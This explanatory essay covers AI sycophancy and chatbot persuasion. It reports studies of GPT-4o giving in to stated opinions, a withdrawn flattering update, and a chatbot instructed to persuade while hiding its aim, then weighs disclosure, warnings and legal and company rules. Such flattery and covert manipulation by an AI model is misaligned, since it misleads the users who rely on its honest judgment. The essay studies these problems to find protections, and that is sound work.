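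People may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier study, led by Mrinank Sharma, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that the same study found sycophancy in all five leading assistants it tested. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the findings are better evidence of how sycophancy arises than of how common it is now.

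This kind of training resembles what Kelman called means control, because agreement brings a reward, but here the reward comes during training. A chatbot that later tells a user her business plan is excellent gains nothing from her approval at that moment, so its agreement is closer to a habit than to an attempt to please her.

### What a user loses when a model simply agrees

Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Has the Final Say?*, asked GPT-4o which of two applicants was better suited to a job as an airline pilot, then had it choose one. With no other opinions in the prompt, its choice differed from its first judgment 1.3 percent of the time. It switched 40.2 percent of the time when the prompt said that one person preferred the other applicant, and 99.9 percent of the time when eight people did.

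Current models may give in more or less often than GPT-4o did, but the harm to the user can be calculated for any rate. Suppose a manager has chosen one of two applicants and has a 50 percent chance of being right, while the model's own choice would be right 80 percent of the time. If she asks the model before revealing her choice, as Arlinghaus and colleagues recommend, and it picks the same applicant, her chance of being right rises to 80 percent.

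If she reveals her choice first, and the model switches to her choice in 40 percent of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, its agreement raises the chance to only 63 percent. If it always switches, its agreement leaves the chance at 50 percent. She may still feel more confident, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did when several AIs agreed.

If the model gives in equally often whether its own choice was right or wrong, its objections would still be as informative as before. If it objects after she tells it her choice, the chance that she is right falls to 20 percent, the same as if she had asked first. But she would hear only three in every five of the objections it would otherwise have made, and in the other two cases it would agree with her.

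## Safeguards that have been tested and rules that apply

A manager who wants a model's own opinion can get it by asking before she gives hers. People have less protection against a chatbot that argues for someone else's position, partly because they may not know it is doing so. Researchers have therefore tested whether telling them helps.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* took place in July 2026, just before a European rule began requiring companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI. Each of the 1,500 British participants rated a policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers described the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to persuade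 people with facts and not to reveal this goal.

About a third of participants saw no label. Another third saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the messages came from an AI. For the rest, the card and banner also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Their card quoted the position the chatbot would argue for from those instructions and warned that the chatbot would not admit its aim.

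| What participants saw | Average move toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's purpose | 6.3 points |

Disclosing the purpose reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone, after adjusting for participants' earlier opinions. The label by itself made no real difference, probably because people didn't need it. Among those who saw no label, 98 percent knew they had talked to an AI, and 30 percent wrongly remembered seeing a label.

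People who knew the chatbot's purpose said they had looked harder for flaws and argued back more in their heads. They were also more likely to disagree openly, with 15.5 percent using a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I doubt" in their messages, compared with 7.5 percent of those who saw only the AI label. They rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, though they were not significantly angrier. They also thought less of the campaign's methods and favored stronger penalties for the campaign.

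Some of the 6.83 points may reflect what people were willing to admit. Someone who has just read that a chatbot was instructed to change their opinion might find its argument convincing but report less change in the second rating to avoid looking gullible. The disclosure could also have made people discount sound arguments, since it gave no information about whether the chatbot's claims were true. The researchers add that the disclosure's effect may weaken as people get used to seeing it.

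### Why disclosure backfired with human advisers

In the lottery experiments, disclosure had the opposite effect: more people took the worse lottery when the adviser admitted to profiting from it. But disclosure made people warier of the advice in both cases, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The lottery choosers often followed the advice anyway, because the adviser was watching and would lose the chance of a prize if they refused. The people who talked to the chatbot did not have to refuse anyone, because they moved sliders on a form that was never shown to it.

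The notice about the chatbot was also less likely than an adviser's admission to sound like a request for a favor, because few people expect a program to suffer if it fails to persuade them. The campaign presumably wanted participants' support, but they weren't talking to anyone from the campaign who might be disappointed.

Who makes the disclosure may matter too. The card appeared on the survey page and did not come from the chatbot. In the lottery experiments, disclosure also did less harm when it came in a note from the experimenters. A shop's chatbot that mentions its commission while asking for the order would be more like the human adviser. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot disclose its purpose and then ask for a donation before the conversation ends. Until then, putting the disclosure outside the chat seems safer.

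### A general warning about AI

A campaign might not disclose its chatbot's purpose, or might lie about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that doesn't depend on the campaign's honesty. The warning explained in a few sentences that language models can make mistakes and may present information selectively, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

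In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that usually argued against their views. In the first, on housing, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, on 15 topics, it reduced persuasion by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Another group in the second experiment was also told which side the model would take, and for them the reduction was 3.5 points. The general warning may therefore account for most of the reduction, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest extra benefit from disclosing the model's side.

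Orchinik and Rand combined the results and estimated that warnings cut persuasion by 48 percent. But the combined reduction was 2.1 points, and people who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction of only about a quarter. The calculations weight the two experiments differently, so neither fraction is exact. Some of the 8.4 points was also probably regression to the mean, because the model usually argued against people's initial views. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

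In the first experiment, participants gave four opinion ratings and chose which of two nonprofits should receive $100, one that works against gentrification or one that promotes denser housing. Orchinik and Rand averaged the ratings with the choice, which they scored as 0 or 100, so a person who switched nonprofits moved their average by 20 points. If the warning had stopped 9 people in every 100 from switching and changed nothing else, it would have produced the whole 1.8-point effect. We therefore can't tell from the combined score whether the warning changed people's opinions, their choice of nonprofit, or both.

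Trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could be due to chance, so the warning does not seem to have turned people against AI in general. But neither experiment tested whether the warning would also stop people from accepting something true and useful.

Warnings don't always work. They failed to protect people who wrote with a biased autocomplete assistant, and in the conspiracy experiments, people who knew the AI would try to change their minds were persuaded nearly as much as the rest. The topic may partly explain why warnings work in some cases and not others. Orchinik and Rand point out that contested political issues usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. A person who learns they are hearing only one side of a housing debate therefore has good reason to discount it. But if they are told why a flag appeared to wave on the moon, they can judge the explanation whatever the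 motive of the person or program that gave it.

### Changing how people decide

Warnings make people doubt a chatbot, but this may not help someone who already doubts it and finds it awkward to say no. Other safeguards would change the circumstances in which people decide. Orchinik and Rand note that few studies have tested ways to protect people from persuasion by chatbots, and most of the evidence on these measures comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

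One option is to have people decide outside the conversation. When experimenters tested this with human advisers, many of the lottery choosers changed their minds once the adviser had left. The evidence with chatbots is indirect. In the petition experiments, people signed on a separate page after the chat, and the chatbots still produced many more signatures. A separate page evidently doesn't remove a chatbot's influence. It might reduce that influence, but nobody in those experiments signed inside the chat for comparison.

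Some products already work this way. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets its personal agents, called dots, buy things for users. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes, the user reviews the seller, items and total before each payment, then approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. This should catch purchases the user never wanted, but it may do less for a user whom the agent has just talked into booking a hotel room, since the approval comes moments later. Users also no longer have to type in their card details, which used to give them another minute to reconsider.

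A delay before asking people to confirm a decision would give them longer to reconsider. Researchers have asked people about their views weeks or months after they talked to a chatbot, but they were measuring how long persuasion lasts, not testing whether a delay protects people from decisions they would regret. A delay should help people who said yes only to end the conversation, provided that the second question doesn't press them to be consistent. "You agreed on Tuesday to move your pension. Do you still want to?" reminds them of a commitment, whereas a form listing both pension plans for them to choose from does not. With either version, some people who sincerely wanted to switch would not confirm because they had forgotten why.

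Making it easier to refuse has had mixed results between people. Telling students that they could keep their phones made little difference to how many handed them over, but letting the lottery choosers reverse their decisions in private had a large effect. A cancel button may therefore protect people better than a statement of their rights. European Union law already gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. With chatbots, the companion-app experiments tested the opposite by making it harder to leave, and people stayed longer than they did after a plain goodbye.

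The company could also ask users to explain the decision in their own words. A user who can't give any reason may well have agreed just to be agreeable, but giving reasons doesn't show that a user believes them. Ruth could have recited all three of Daniel's premises about driving at night without intending to take the bus. Explaining the decision could also persuade users who had only agreed outwardly, because the students who had to write essays arguing for higher tuition fees moved toward the position they had argued.

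Asking for the strongest objection would probably be better. Tomaino's experiments with chatbots provide some evidence for this, since the AI's advantage in persuasion shrank when the researchers asked participants to try to persuade it. Asking users to write down their own view before the conversation might also help, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard's students. But those students were judging the lengths of lines, and it is harder to have a view in advance on a pension.

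### Whether the extra steps are worth the trouble

Someone who asks a chatbot to book a hotel may not want to explain the choice, wait two days and confirm it. A program that keeps asking adults whether they are sure treats them as if they can't make their own decisions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance for its model, Askell and Carlsmith warn against unnecessary caveats, condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions, and checking in more often than simple tasks require. They also say that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe.

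The objection doesn't apply to some of the measures. Providing a cancel button doesn't imply that anyone has poor judgment, and a user who is happy with a purchase can ignore it. But everyone has to answer a second question, so its benefit has to justify the inconvenience.

Suppose 1,000 people agree to buy something in a chat, and 100 of them do so only to end the conversation. Asking everyone a second question takes 20 seconds per person, or about five and a half hours in total. If the product is a $200 subscription, the question could save people up to $20,000. If it is a $1 song, the question could save them at most $100, or about $18 per hour spent answering, and most people would rather not be asked.

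The extra steps make sense when a decision is expensive or hard to undo, and when the company behind the chatbot profits if the user agrees. They work better when they are rare, since people who see the same question ten times a day will stop reading it. Users could be allowed to turn the question off, but preferably a chatbot that is selling them something would not suggest it.

### The European ban on manipulation

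Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Its first clause, in INNOQ's online copy of the Act, covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must be intended to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only when all the conditions are met. One of them is harm, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the banned techniques as significantly harmful.

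The clause is about behavior and decisions, so it could protect a user who complies without believing, perhaps even better than it protects one who is deceived into a false opinion and never acts on it. But the other conditions exclude many cases. Suppose an investment firm's chatbot tells a widower that a young employee will lose her job unless he moves his $80,000 pension to the firm. He thinks it's a bad investment but moves the money because he feels sorry for her, and he loses half of it.

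If the employee doesn't exist, the clause probably applies, because the chatbot deceived him about something that mattered to his decision and the harm was serious. If she exists and will lose her job, the case is much harder. He knew the relevant facts and understood that the investment was poor, so the firm could say he made an informed decision. His lawyer would have to argue that guilt can impair a person's ability to decide even without deception. The lottery choosers were in a similar position, because they could read every prize on the form.

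Less serious cases would not meet the harm requirement. A companion app that begs users to stay uses a manipulative technique, but a few extra minutes of chat are unlikely to count as significant harm on their own.

The rule that people must be told when they are talking to an AI is in Article 50 of the same law and took effect in August 2026. It applies to ordinary chatbots and does not depend on harm, but the British experiment suggests that it will do little to reduce persuasion. The researchers propose adding a disclosure of purpose. Their model is the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how.

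### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies' own rules cover much more than the law does, because they have no harm threshold. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, this meant that models could not omit important viewpoints, and that developers building on them could not have them pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI's later *Model Spec* (2025) added a commitment not to let its models be used for manipulation at scale or for "undermining human autonomy".

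In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

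The rule against steering would not cover many users who agree without being convinced. A model could present both sides of a question fairly, and a tired user could still say "fine, do that" to finish the conversation. The value of human agency fits this case better, since that user has hardly chosen for himself. But the model would have to notice that he was unconvinced, and a satisfied user might type the same words.

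The British experiment also shows how much the rules leave to developers. The researchers told an OpenAI model to argue for one side of a political question and hide its aim, and it declined at the start of only 5 of the 1,500 conversations. The model didn't give users a balanced view, but whether it broke the rules is debatable, because participants knew that the chat came from a campaign.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Claude may use evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. They consider it a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them, or expects that the person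 would be upset to find out.

The test can catch problems that the list of permitted methods would miss. Suppose Claude answers every doubt a user raises with six more facts, all true, until the user gives up and agrees. Evidence is a permitted method, but Claude would hardly be comfortable telling the user, "I'm giving you more than you can check, so that you'll stop objecting." But if Claude gives the facts because it thinks the user wants them, it has nothing to hide and passes the test, even though the user has stopped listening.

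The constitution also says that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. The users who sent messages Claude had written and later said the words weren't theirs did not endorse their reliance on it. A rule against pressure would not have helped them. Claude would have had to predict their regret, perhaps by asking before they sent the message whether it sounded like them.

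The constitution is stricter about Claude's own agreement. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should not tell even well-meant white lies or give vague answers to placate someone. If a user presents a clever argument for crossing one of Claude's absolute limits, such as by helping with a biological weapon, Claude may admit that it has no immediate answer and still refuse.
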